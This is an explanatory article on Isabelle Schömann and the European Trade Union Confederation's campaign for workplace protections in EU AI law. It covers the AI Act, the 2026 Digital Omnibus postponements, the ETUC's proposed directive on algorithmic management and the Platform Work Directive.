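# Isabelle Schömann and the European trade unions' demands on AI regulation

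## Who Isabelle Schömann is and how the ETUC takes part in EU lawmaking

Isabelle Schömann is a French labour lawyer and deputy general secretary of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents national trade union confederations and European sector federations to the European Union. She has led its work on artificial intelligence since 2019. Through most of that time the ETUC has pressed the EU's institutions on whether a general law on AI products is enough to protect workers, or whether they need a separate labour law for software that helps to hire, monitor or dismiss them. The EU adopted a general law, the AI Act, in 2024. The ETUC holds that a product law cannot replace labour law, and it wants a separate directive, an EU law that each member state carries over into its national law. Employers' organisations dispute the need for one.

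### From labour law research to the ETUC's leadership

Schömann came to AI policy from labour law. According to the ETUC's *Isabelle Schömann*, a curriculum vitae from her first term, she took a postgraduate degree at the University of Paris I in 1994, with a thesis on how France and Germany guarantee the right to work. After eight years at the Berlin Social Science Center, she joined the European Trade Union Institute, the ETUC's research centre, in 2002. She coordinated a network of trade union labour lawyers there and advised the ETUC in negotiations with employers on stress, harassment and telework. The institute's staff page, ETUI-REHS's *Isabelle Schömann*, lists among her research fields workers' rights to information and consultation, and the relation between binding law and "soft law", the voluntary codes and commitments that companies take on. The choice between binding and voluntary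 rules recurs in the later argument about AI at work.

From 2016 to 2019 she worked inside the European Commission as principal adviser to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board. The board checks the quality of impact assessments, the studies of costs and benefits that accompany major proposals for new laws. She had already studied how the Commission's drive to simplify regulation affected labour rights, and she later attacked the "one in, one out" approach to new EU rules in a column for the online magazine Social Europe.

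The ETUC's Vienna congress elected Isabelle Schömann confederal secretary in May 2019, and its Berlin congress made her deputy general secretary in May 2023. According to an ETUC biography, her portfolio by then covered workers' information, consultation and participation; legal affairs; digitalisation, with a focus on AI; industrial policy; the single market; and gender equality. She was therefore responsible for both AI and worker participation, which the ETUC treats as a single subject in its texts on AI.

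### What the ETUC is and whose words its resolutions are

National union confederations founded the ETUC in 1973, largely to speak to the European Economic Community with one voice. They left open whether it should mainly lobby the European institutions or act as a trade union itself. Hyman and Gumbrell-McCormick (2024) find the question still unsettled in *Towards a European system of industrial relations*, a history published by the ETUC's own institute. The ETUC had 45 million members, in around 90 national confederations from 39 countries and 10 European sector federations, according to *The ETUC*, an interview with Schömann from her first term by KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standards.

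An organisation of that breadth forms its positions by committee. In December 2022, the ETUC submitted a draft resolution on algorithmic systems at work to its Executive Committee for adoption (ETUC, 2022). The cover sheet lists Schömann as the confederal secretary in charge and Stefan Gran as advisor, but does not show who wrote which parts of the text. Once adopted, a resolution is the position of the whole confederation.

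The content reflects this too. The ETUC's *Resolution on the European strategies on artificial intelligence and data*, which the Executive Committee adopted on 2 July 2020, calls for a European legal framework but adds that it must leave national labour market models and the autonomy of national unions and employers intact. That reservation makes most sense for affiliates in countries where collective agreements regulate work more than statutes do. Schömann's columns and interviews are better evidence of her own views than either document.

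### The treaty articles on which the dispute turns

The EU can legislate only where its treaties empower it to, and the treaty article a law is based on limits what that law can contain. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that goods and services can circulate in the internal market. But the second paragraph of Article 114 exempts provisions "relating to the rights and interests of employed persons". In the December 2022 draft, the ETUC concluded that a law on this basis cannot, by definition, regulate workers' rights. It added that this would have done no harm if the Commission had dealt only with the sale of AI systems and not their use.

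A market law can still cover workers in some ways despite the exemption. The AI Act classes much of the software for hiring and managing staff as high-risk and sets requirements for it. But the EU cannot easily use Article 114 to give workers' representatives new rights against their employer.

Article 153 covers social policy, including working conditions, health and safety, and the information and consultation of workers. It allows directives that set minimum standards, which member states may exceed. It does not cover pay, the right of association, the right to strike or lock-outs. In most of the fields relevant here, the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments can pass a directive. Co-determination, where workers' representatives share in a decision, requires unanimity among governments, so a right to be told about an algorithm is much easier to legislate than a right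 to veto it.

The ETUC also has a formal role in social policy proposals. Under Article 154, the Commission must consult the "social partners", the recognised European organisations of employers and workers, twice: first on the possible direction of EU action, then on the content of the planned proposal. The partners may then decide to negotiate an agreement themselves within nine months, unless they and the Commission extend the period. Under Article 155, either national unions and employers implement the agreement through their own procedures, or the signatories jointly ask the Council, where the governments sit, to adopt a decision that makes it EU law.

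Hyman and Gumbrell-McCormick trace this arrangement to 1991. Until then, the main employers' organisation had resisted serious negotiations at European level, but the prospect of legislation from the Commission encouraged it to sign an agreement with the ETUC, which the governments then built into the Maastricht Treaty. On their account, employers bargain more readily when the alternative is a law. They also report a worry that the procedure lets EU authorities leave regulation to employers and unions. The record is mixed. The European University Institute's *ShaPE Final report* notes that an agreement on parental leave became a directive but one for hairdressers did not.

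The Commission is now following the two-round procedure for its planned Quality Jobs Act. It opened the first round in December 2025 (European Commission, 2025) and the second, which includes algorithmic management, on 20 July 2026 (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026).

No such duty applies to a law under Article 114. When the Commission prepared its AI legislation in 2020, the ETUC sent its views to a consultation open to everyone. The ETUC has a more established role in the bodies that write technical standards, including standards meant to support the AI Act. Schömann told KAN that the ETUC takes part directly in the European standards committees, though the national standards bodies hold the votes.

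### The 2020 framework agreement on digitalisation

Before the Commission proposed any law on AI, the ETUC and the employers tried to settle the matter between themselves. They negotiated from June 2019 to March 2020 and signed a framework agreement on digitalisation on 22 June 2020. The ETUC signed for the workers, together with a liaison committee for professional and managerial staff. The employers' signatories were BusinessEurope, SMEunited for crafts and small firms, and CEEP (now SGI Europe) for public services.

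The ETUC's spokesperson in the talks was Esther Lynch, then a senior official of the confederation and later its general secretary. The ETUC's *European Social Partners Framework Agreement on Digitalisation Interpretation Guide* (2022), which prints the agreement with a commentary, credits her and three staff members by name, along with the rest of the negotiating delegation. Schömann headed digitalisation policy during the talks and had sat on earlier delegations, but the guide does not name her or show that she negotiated this agreement.

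The text has two layers. One is a procedure of five stages: management and workers' representatives explore the technology together, map its benefits and risks, agree on a strategy, adopt measures, and then monitor the results and start again. The employers cared most about this part, the ETUC recalls in its commentary, while the unions wanted to fix the issues themselves. The compromise added four themes:

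- Digital skills and job security. The employer pays for training that it asks a worker to take because of digital change, or the cost follows the collective agreement or national practice.
- Connecting and disconnecting. Workers are not obliged to be contactable outside working hours. Whether to name a "right to disconnect" was so contentious that the negotiators finished this chapter among the last.
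- AI and the "human in control" principle.
- Human dignity and surveillance. Employers should tie data collection to a concrete and transparent purpose and should not store data for some undefined future use.

The AI chapter opens with the statement that human control over machines and AI "should be guaranteed in the workplace". It calls for risk assessments that cover psychological as well as physical safety, freedom from unfair bias, and explanations whose depth depends on how serious the consequences are. Where an employer uses AI to recruit, evaluate, promote or dismiss, workers should receive information, and an affected worker can request human intervention or contest the decision. All of this appears under the heading "Measures to be considered". Next to the fairness clause, the ETUC's commentary describes a right to have a human make the decision, but the agreement only lets workers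 request human intervention.

The signatories also did not define "human in control", so a manager who approves a software ranking without examining it might comply. The ETUC repeated the phrase ten days after the signing in its July 2020 resolution, where it cited the agreement and argued that the principle "human remains in control" should apply to both workers and managers. Elsewhere in the resolution, it referred to humans remaining "in command". The ETUC has used both expressions since, and it acknowledged in its December 2022 draft that the principle still needed a definition.

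### How the agreement fared

The signatories chose the first of the two ways under Article 155, so the agreement never became EU law. National unions and employers had three years, until June 2023, to carry it out, and were to report every year. The ETUC regards it as binding on every member organisation of the signatories, but these members commit themselves to promote and implement measures "where necessary", which weakens the obligation. The labour lawyer David Mangan objected in a blog post soon after the signing that the agreement offers only a process (Mangan, in *Re*). UNI Europa, the federation of service workers' unions, had taken part in the talks and was more positive. Its regional secretary, Oliver Roethig, welcomed the recognition that profit cannot be the only interest steering digital change (UNI Europa, *European Social Partner Framework Agreement on Digitalisation*).

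In *The European Framework Agreement on Digitalisation*, Battista (2024) found that the agreement's reports for 2021 and 2022 contained nothing from France, Italy, Slovenia, Slovakia or Lithuania, and that Germany and Sweden had contributed only to the first. He wrote that these gaps were probably the agreement's first failure, since national partners were meant to learn from one another.

The third report, *Implementation of the ETUC/BusinessEurope/SMEunited/SGI Europe Framework agreement on Digitalisation* (2023), by ETUC, BusinessEurope, SMEunited and SGI Europe, has the same weakness. The entries for France, Lithuania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain and Sweden are blank. Those for Greece, Hungary, Italy and Portugal come from employers alone, and the text under "Croatia" describes Czech organisations and projects. That leaves 16 of the 27 member states, including Denmark, where the partners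 were still having the agreement translated, and Luxembourg, where talks the unions had requested in April 2021 had not yet begun.

The results that the partners did report mostly concerned skills, telework and disconnecting. In Belgium, the clearest case, sectors had filed 29 collective agreements on disconnecting and companies another 340. Belgian sectors had to make such arrangements, and where a sector had not, its firms with at least 20 employees had to make their own. The Belgian National Labour Council was about to start considering AI. Austrian organisations listed events, guides and a research project on AI, and Maltese ones ran a survey and two seminars. The Dutch did more, reporting union meetings on working with algorithms and a network of more than twenty laboratories for human-centred AI, to which employers contributed.

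Two further entries from ETUC, BusinessEurope, SMEunited and SGI Europe concern the choice between agreement and law. The Estonian partners explained that agreements on subjects other than wages, working time and rest time bind only the members of the organisations that sign them, so implementation in Estonia would have to come mostly through legislation. In Poland, all the trade unions backed a bill that would oblige employers to disclose the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions. The employers were sceptical, and in their joint entry the two sides predicted that consensus on the point would be difficult. Hungarian employers, however, wrote that supervision and transparency of AI were insufficient and that more regulation was justified.

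These reports are weak evidence about what changed in workplaces. The organisations described their own activities, and several of the German collective agreements they listed date from before 2020. A blank entry also does not prove that nothing happened. Italy reported nothing, but Battista learned from the Polish report of a project that involved an Italian union. The pandemic, the war in Ukraine and inflation also took up much of the three years. Still, the signatories would have had good reason to report widespread bargaining over AI if the agreement had produced it.

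ETUC, BusinessEurope, SGI Europe and SMEunited have since held four seminars and a final conference, in Brussels in May 2024, and built an online collection of examples. On their joint website, they promise to post the full implementation report, due in 2024, "upon adoption". Since June 2025, any signatory has had the right to request a review of the agreement.

In a July 2020 resolution, the ETUC called for binding rules on AI at work, a year before the first implementation report was due. The disappointing results therefore cannot have been the original reason for the demand, but they weakened the case for leaving the matter to voluntary agreement.

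## What the ETUC asked of the AI Act and what the law contains

### The answer to the Commission's White Paper

The ETUC wrote its July 2020 resolution in response to the European Commission's White Paper of February 2020, which set out options before the Commission drafted a law. In it, the Commission suggested binding rules only for "high-risk" AI and voluntary self-regulation for the rest. It also promised that AI used in recruitment, or in situations that affect workers' rights, would always count as high-risk. The ETUC welcomed the promise and asked the Commission to extend it to the working conditions and career prospects of all employed persons.

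The ETUC also wanted the AI Act to apply the precautionary principle, which allows lawmakers to restrict a technology before it is proved harmful. It wanted employers to carry the burden of proof when AI harmed a worker, because workers have little access to the information they would need to make a case. The ETUC regretted that the Commission had not mentioned Article 88 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That article lets member states set more specific rules for employees' data, by statute or through collective agreements, so it offered a way to improve protection without a new AI law.

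The ETUC already showed its distrust of self-regulation in the resolution. It asked for an independent body to audit every algorithm-based decision that affects workers, and it accepted private standards only as a supplement to binding law.

### Schömann's letter of June 2021

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, included software for recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and monitoring, so the Commission had kept much of its promise. Schömann nevertheless wrote to members of the European Parliament on 7 June that it had "failed to address the workplace dimension". The letter she signed, the ETUC's *European Trade Union Confederation Assessment of the AI regulation* (2021), has nearly the same text as a position on the ETUC's website, *Commission's proposal for a regulation on Artificial Intelligence* (2021),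 so the demands were the organisation's.

**All workplace AI should be high-risk.** Schömann argued that applications which look harmless can damage workers' privacy or health, alone or in combination. She gave no example, but an employer who combined data from a door log, a shift planner and a messaging tool could reconstruct much of a worker's day. The demand went further than the one in 2020, since "any AI system implemented in the workplace" would include a spam filter. But the list at the end of the same letter uses the narrower 2020 wording, applications "impacting workers' rights and working conditions". It is unclear which version the ETUC would have settled for.

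**An outside body should assess employment software.** The Commission's proposal left providers of employment software to check, before sale, that it met the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Providers have a commercial interest in the result of this conformity assessment. Schömann wrote that such assessments would lack neutrality and asked for an authorised third party "at the minimum". A labour-law commentator had made the same objection on the day of the proposal, in Wolters Kluwer's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI* (2021), and noted that some other high-risk systems did need an outside assessor.

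**No regulatory sandboxes for workplace systems.** A sandbox lets a developer test a system under an authority's supervision before it goes on the market. Schömann gave no reason for excluding workplace systems. The reason is probably that a trial with real staff exposes them to software not yet shown to comply with the rules, and employees cannot easily refuse to take part. According to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the later deal, lawmakers saw sandboxes mainly as help for smaller firms.

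**The ETUC wanted private standards bodies to have less influence.** The Act sets general requirements, such as that human oversight be effective and data sufficiently representative. European standards organisations turn these into technical specifications, and a provider who follows a recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law. The organisations that write the standards therefore decide much of what the law means in practice. Schömann wrote that most of them suffer from a "democratic deficit". She wanted Europe to write its own standards instead of adopting international ones, and she worried that standards could interfere with collective agreements.

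The ETUC wanted unions to help govern the European AI Board, which the Commission planned to set up to coordinate how the Act is applied. Schömann rejected the alternative, an expert group that would occasionally hear unions "together with a plethora of other organisations". Workers' representatives have legal rights to information and consultation, and she expected those rights to deteriorate if unions became one stakeholder among many.

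She also asked that employers themselves be required to respect existing rights to information, consultation and participation as a condition of compliance, and to teach workers enough about AI to recognise harm and react to it.

### The fear for national labour law

An internal market regulation aims to let products that meet one set of rules be sold in every EU country, whereas a labour directive sets minimum standards. If the regulation fully covers an issue, a government that adds stricter conditions may be obstructing trade.

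The Wolters Kluwer commentator feared that the AI Act could become a "ceiling" for labour protection and not a "floor", overriding stricter national laws. Several countries ban or severely limit technology that monitors workers, or require employers to involve unions and works councils first, and Spain had just introduced rules on algorithmic transparency. A company might argue that such national restrictions no longer applied to its software because the software complied with the Act.

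Parliament responded by including an opening clause in its 2023 position, and a version of it became Article 2(11). According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act does not prevent the EU or member states from keeping or introducing laws "more favourable to workers" on employers' use of AI. It also allows more favourable collective agreements. This was the unions' clearest success, though it protects workers only where a legislature has enacted, or a union has negotiated, better terms.

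### The dispute over "significant risk"

The Commission's proposal classified every system listed in Annex III as high-risk. In May 2023, Parliament's committees amended Article 6 so that a listed system would be high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk" of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. In the ETUC's *MEPs leave workers' rights loophole in AI Act*, Schömann objected that this could leave workers' safety and rights at risk. When the full Parliament approved the text on 14 June, she asked, in the ETUC's *AI: Parliament protects workers' rights*, for the condition to be deleted.

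In the notes to both statements, the ETUC argued that nobody can show how serious a system's effects will be before it is in use. Providers make this judgement themselves, and the ETUC expected them to admit that their products carried some risk but call it insignificant. Parliament wanted providers to notify an authority when they reached this conclusion, but the ETUC thought this would only lead them to choose the country with the weakest supervision. In June it added that the condition contradicted the precautionary principle, because doubt about a system's effects would become a reason to leave it unregulated.

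There is a good case for some filter, however, because the same list covers both a program that ranks job applicants and one that copies their details from CVs into a spreadsheet. Without an exception, both providers would have to meet the same requirements for risk management, documentation and conformity assessment. In its account of the exception, the law firm Freshfields gives the similar examples of turning unstructured data into structured data and sorting documents into predefined categories.

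The final Act keeps the phrase but ties it to conditions. As *Article 6 classification rules for high risk AI systems* reproduces it, Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also meet at least one of four tests:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
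- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including performance at work. Most software that scores or ranks individual workers should therefore fall outside the exemption, which makes the loophole much smaller than the one Schömann attacked in 2023. Her point about self-assessment still holds, because providers decide for themselves whether their systems are exempt, and the final Act dropped the requirement to notify an authority. They only have to document their reasoning and enter the system in a public EU database.

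### What the Act of 2024 gave workers

Parliament and Council negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The table compares it with what the ETUC had asked for since 2020.

| Demand | Provision in the 2024 Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep stricter national laws and collective agreements | Article 2(11) allows both | Won |
| Oblige employers to provide AI literacy | Article 4: providers and deployers must ensure a sufficient level among staff and others who operate AI for them | Largely won |
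| Prevent undue surveillance | Article 5(1)(f) bans emotion recognition at work, except for medical or safety reasons | Won in part |
| Class all workplace AI as high-risk | Annex III, point 4, covers hiring, promotion, dismissal, monitoring, evaluation and task allocation based on behaviour or personal traits; Article 6(3) allows exemptions | Won in part |
| Make information, consultation and participation compulsory | Article 26(7) requires information | Won in part |
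| Require risk assessment before use | Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from some deployers | Won in part |
| Put the burden of proof on employers | Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation | Lost, with a partial substitute |
| Have outsiders assess employment software | The provider assesses it | Lost |
| Keep sandboxes out of the workplace | Article 57 contains no such exception | Lost |
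| Give unions a role in the AI Board | Article 65 gives the seats to member states | Lost |
| Limit the role of standards bodies | Article 40 keeps the presumption of conformity | Lost |

Several of the partial gains are narrower than they look. In June 2023 the ETUC praised Parliament for a duty to consult workers and their unions before AI enters the workplace. *Article 26* of the final text, as published by the European Commission, only requires employers to "inform workers' representatives and the affected workers" before they use a high-risk system. Under *Recital 92*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, duties to consult in other laws continue to apply. The new duty therefore adds most in workplaces that those laws do not cover, such as those that are too small.

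Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This partly meets the "human in control" principle of the 2020 agreement with employers. But the commentator had wanted explicit protection from disciplinary action for supervisors who overrule a system, and the article does not provide it.

Article 27, which requires an assessment of an AI system's effect on fundamental rights, leaves out most private employers. It applies to public bodies, to private firms that provide public services, and to certain uses in credit and insurance. A retailer that buys scheduling software does not have to make this assessment.

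Article 86 covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to *Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian regulator RTR, the deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The worker still has to bring any claim under another law. The explanation could help a good deal in discrimination claims, because it may supply facts that suggest discrimination. Once the worker has shown such facts, EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer.

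The ban on emotion recognition also has a gap, because the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude systems used for personal training, provided that the results do not reach human resources staff and cannot affect the person's job or promotion. *AI at Work* (2025), by the European office of the digital rights organisation CDT, criticises this exception because the text of the ban does not contain it and employers could oblige workers to take part in such training.

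The AI Act gives unions a secondary role in governance. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The EU's AI Act*, an analysis from June 2024, employers' and workers' organisations can sit on an Advisory Forum alongside industry, academia and civil society. This is close to the arrangement Schömann rejected in 2021.

The ETUC's usual explanation for such results, that a product law cannot regulate workers' rights, fits only some of them. It helps explain why the Act omits worker consultation, though Parliament had been willing to include it, but not why the ETUC lost on conformity assessment. Outside testing is common in product law, and the Act provides for it for certain biometric systems. Lawmakers could have required it for hiring software too, but chose not to.

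### How the unions judged the result

While the agreed text awaited adoption, industriAll Europe, the federation of manufacturing, mining and energy unions, welcomed the protection of better national laws and the duty to inform. It regretted that negotiators had "relegated" consultation to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles. It also repeated the ETUC's criticism that nobody can determine a "significant" risk in advance. Its acting joint general secretary, Isabelle Barthès, called the improvements welcome but "not enough".

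Schömann reached a similar verdict in a March 2026 statement, which industriAll Europe republished. She called the Act "an important first step" but said it "did little" to ensure that employers introduce AI in a way that respects workers' rights and safety standards. Her praise has some basis, since the Act put hiring and management software under EU-wide requirements for the first time. But by the time of her statement, lawmakers were already postponing those requirements.

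### The Digital Omnibus of 2026

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply to employment software from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before that date and postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the regulation postponed the rules from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, therefore, the Act does not yet oblige any employer to tell staff about a high-risk system.

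Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because the technical standards were late, many national authorities were not in place, and companies would have faced much higher costs if they had had to comply without either. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council also presented the change as a step towards a more competitive Europe. The delay partly bears out Schömann's warning about standards. She had worried about what private bodies would write into them, but it was their slowness that helped determine when workers would get the protection.

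The postponement also has a permanent effect. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules do not apply to systems that were on the market before the starting date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers deployers as well as providers, and it extends to new copies of the same model. An employer could buy an unchanged 2027 hiring program in 2029 without having to give staff the notice required by Article 26(7). Public authorities, however, have to bring their systems into line by August 2030. The original Act contained the same kind of exemption, but the postponement gives providers another sixteen months to place employment systems on the market under it.

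Two smaller changes bear on the demands of 2021. First, providers and deployers must now "support the development" of AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The lawmakers argued that a strict duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones most. Second, providers who declare themselves exempt under Article 6(3) must still register but no longer have to publish a summary of their grounds. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* welcomes the decision to keep the register but objects that outsiders will find it harder to check whether providers have classified their systems correctly.

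The unions fought hardest over the rules for AI in machinery. Until 2026, AI used as a safety component in certain machines fell directly under the Act's high-risk requirements. The Omnibus moves these requirements into the EU's separate Machinery Regulation, where the Commission must add equivalent ones by 2 August 2028. Lawmakers wanted to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. The change came at short notice and was long contentious, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

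Schömann responded to the provisional deal in a statement on 8 May, saying that key protections for workers "cannot be thrown under the 'simplification' bulldozer". The ETUC argued in the same statement that the Act already had mechanisms against duplication, so moving machinery out of it would only fragment the safety rules. The Estonian union confederation, EAKL, republished the statement as *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026).

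Two of her colleagues in the ETUC's leadership, Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani, developed the argument in Social Europe in August. They describe a forklift that does not brake because its AI fails to recognise a person, and that keeps no record that would show why. They warn of a two-year limbo before the Machinery Regulation contains rules for such a case. But the rules for AI in other regulated products are also delayed until August 2028, so this gap results from the general postponement. The move to the Machinery Regulation adds uncertainty about whether the Commission will carry over every safeguard.

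The ETUC's other objection concerned the definition of a "safety component", which often determines whether AI in a product is high-risk. The Omnibus excludes systems used solely for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or performance optimisation, where safety is not at issue, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The forklift's emergency brake would still qualify, since its purpose is to prevent injury and its failure could cause one. Software that sets the pace of work is harder to classify, because it can exhaust people while functioning as intended. It would have to come under the employment heading of Annex III instead, which covers task allocation only where the system relies on individual behaviour or personal traits, or where it also monitors and evaluates workers.

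Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. After that vote, Schömann said that, with the Act's "already limited references to the workplace" at risk, the EU needed legislation specifically on AI at work. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

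## The directive on algorithmic systems at work that the ETUC proposes

The separate legislation that Schömann called for in March 2026 had been ETUC policy for more than three years. The ETUC (2022) outlined it in a resolution, with Schömann as the secretary in charge. The Executive Committee adopted the resolution on 6 December 2022, while Parliament and the Council were still working on the AI Act. The committee went somewhat further than the ETUC's draft by restoring the 2021 demand for third-party assessment, now with unions involved, and adding that workers or their representatives must be able to correct a biased decision.

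### Why the ETUC wants collective control

The resolution is based on the unequal power of employers and workers. Employers can dismiss workers, so a worker may agree to monitoring software only because refusing seems risky. The ETUC concluded that individual consent is not a sufficient basis for such systems and that the employer should need a collective agreement, which a union can refuse on everyone's behalf without putting any one worker at risk.

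Another argument for collective control, which the ETUC did not make, is that individual consent gives workers no influence over a system's purpose or over what counts as good work. Refusing consent can at most exempt the person who refuses. Management software often compares workers with each other, and if one person in 200 refuses to be ranked, the software still ranks the other 199 against almost the same standard.

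The ETUC wrote that AI offered "immense opportunities" for efficiency, fairness and safety. It also claimed, without citing evidence, that earlier digitalisation had gone better where unions helped to shape it.

### From disclosure to a revised decision

The ETUC wanted unions to take part in decisions on developing, buying and configuring a system, "ideally" from the design stage. Before consulting them, the employer would have to provide a complete and understandable overview of the data used to train the system, the data it processes, who has access, and how long the data is kept. The overview would also cover the jobs affected, changes in their demands and stress, new psychological or physical risks, training needs and possible discrimination. Workers would receive a plain-language explanation of what part humans play and where to complain.

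The employer would then assess the effects on working conditions, fundamental rights and equality, with workers' representatives fully involved, and repeat the assessment regularly after introducing the system. Repeat assessments matter because employers can find new uses for old data, for instance when shift-planning software starts to supply figures for performance reviews. Representatives could review the system at regular intervals and demand adjustments or restrictions.

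Few works councils include a programmer, so access to technical information may be of little use to them. The ETUC therefore wanted the directive to establish a right to appoint outside experts at the employer's expense.

The strictest demand is that employers not use algorithmic monitoring unless they prove a justified interest and reach an agreement with the union or workers' representatives. This would in effect give the workers' side a veto, whereas the AI Act only obliges employers to inform workers and their representatives. The demand may also be the hardest to enact. The ETUC wants to base the directive on Article 153, under which a single government could block the measure if lawmakers classed the veto as co-determination.

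Software could "at most" assist with decisions about staff. A person would have to decide, using transparent and proportionate criteria agreed with the workers' side, and could not simply cite the software's result. The ETUC also wanted protection for managers who depart from that result. A manager who keeps a worker the software has marked as weak takes a personal risk, because only managers who follow the software can blame it for a mistake. Employers would have to counter "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer's advice, and give the people who oversee the system enough training and authority.

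Finally, workers would have the right to "check and revise" algorithmic decisions, backed by independent review and complaints mechanisms.

### What employers could not do even with an agreement

The ETUC considered some practices too intrusive to leave to negotiation. Employers would be barred from collecting or processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state. The resolution gives the example of call-centre software that rates an agent's mood without accounting for a recent death in the agent's family. The ban would also cover private conversations, especially those with workers' representatives.

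A second ban covers predictions that violate fundamental rights, such as forecasts of who will join a union or judgements about a worker's politics. The ETUC also warned of software that predicts whether someone wants children, or that bases a promotion on expected future performance, but it did not name either practice in the ban.

The ETUC also wanted to prohibit fully automated decisions that affect the employment relationship. An employer could still use a program to prepare a dismissal, but not to carry one out.

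### Scope and open questions

The proposed directive would cover algorithmic systems "with and without AI". A worker who loses a job because of a score is affected the same way whether a programmer wrote the formula or a model learned it from data. A law limited to AI would also give employers a reason to use simpler software, or to argue that their software isn't AI.

This broad scope fits poorly with the opening of the resolution, where the ETUC argued that AI is dangerous because, unlike older "if-then" programs, it can become incomprehensible even to its makers. That is a reason for special rules on AI. The argument from unequal power supports the wider scope much better. In a footnote, the ETUC partly acknowledged the difference by writing that the level of protection might depend on how much real AI a system uses, but it did not say how.

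Several other points remain vague:

- The scope refers to systems "processing workers' personal data, as well as affecting workers". If either condition is enough, an ordinary payroll program falls under the directive.
- The ETUC asked for an "independent" impact assessment and also for one by the employer. It is unclear whether these are the same.
- Employers could not collect data outside working hours "and/or the place of employment". Read literally, this could rule out recording the work of someone who works from home.
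- The ETUC did not say what happens in a firm without a union or works council, who settles a deadlock, or whether small firms would have lighter duties.
- It set no deadline for revising a decision, and asked for "effective and dissuasive" sanctions without giving amounts.

A resolution need not be as detailed as a draft law, and the ETUC also asked for room for different national labour market systems. But the lack of a rule on deadlock matters, because a veto over monitoring is much weaker if an arbitrator can overrule it.

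### The Platform Work Directive as a model

The ETUC wrote that the new law should "build on the Posting of Worker Directive", but it evidently meant the proposed Platform Work Directive, which the preceding sentences discuss and the resolution abbreviates as "PWD". The posting directive protects workers whose employer sends them temporarily to another EU country and does not deal with algorithms. The draft contained the same mistake.

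The ETUC had helped to shape the platform law from the start. In a resolution of 9 September 2021, the ETUC (2021) answered the Commission's second consultation of the social partners. Its main demand was that people who work through platforms be presumed employees unless the platform proves otherwise. It also wanted platforms to disclose to unions and labour inspectors how their algorithms assign work, rate people and disconnect them, and it called for a complete ban on "algorithmic worker surveillance". The ETUC noted that other businesses also used algorithmic management, and it wanted the law to cover all workers. The Commission's proposal of December 2021 covered only platforms, and a year later the ETUC asked for a directive to cover all other workers.

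The platform law nearly failed, mainly over the presumption of employment. Governments rejected a first deal with Parliament in December 2023. They blocked a second on 16 February 2024, when Germany, Greece and Estonia abstained and France would not support it, according to *EU deal on platform workers falls apart, pushing law into limbo* (Liboreiro, 2024). Greece and Estonia changed sides on 11 March, and ministers approved the deal unchanged, as Agence Europe reported in *Member States’ employment and social affairs ministers finally agree on Platform Work*. UNI Europa reported that the provisions on unions' role in algorithmic management had survived calls to weaken them.

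Ludovic Voet, a confederal secretary, not Schömann, spoke for the ETUC on both occasions. In February he complained in the ETUC's *Platform workers* that governments with links to platform lobbyists had stopped "even the weakest rules possible". In March he called the same text the first of its kind in the world. Both descriptions may be fair, since the Council of the EU's *Employment, Social Policy, Health and Consumer Affairs Council* (2024) also presents it as the first EU law on algorithmic management at work.

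Chapter III of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) regulates algorithmic management in nine articles:

- Article 7 bans the processing of data on emotional or psychological state and on private conversations. Platforms may not predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right such as joining a union, or infer traits such as political opinions, health or migration status. They may not collect data while a person is neither working nor offering to work.
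- Article 8 requires platforms to seek the views of workers and their representatives when they assess data protection risks, and to give the assessment to workers' representatives.
- Article 9 requires written information about the systems, including the main parameters, their relative importance and the grounds for closing an account. Workers' representatives must receive it before the platform uses the system.
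- Article 10 requires an evaluation at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. Staff who oversee the system must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Only a human may suspend or end an account or contract.
- Article 11 gives people a right to an explanation and a review. The platform must answer a request for review within two weeks.
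- Article 12 requires platforms to assess risks to physical and mental health, and forbids using the systems in a way that puts undue pressure on workers.
- Article 13 extends existing rights to information and consultation to the introduction of these systems. Representatives may use an expert, whom the platform must pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country.
- Article 14 requires platforms to inform workers directly where they have no representatives.
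- Article 15 gives representatives of self-employed people some of these rights, limited to the protection of personal data.

The directive's legal bases are Article 153 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, for working conditions, and Article 16, for data protection. Article 16 allows it to protect the data of self-employed people as well. The ETUC named only Article 153 in its 2022 resolution, although much of what it wants to ban concerns data.

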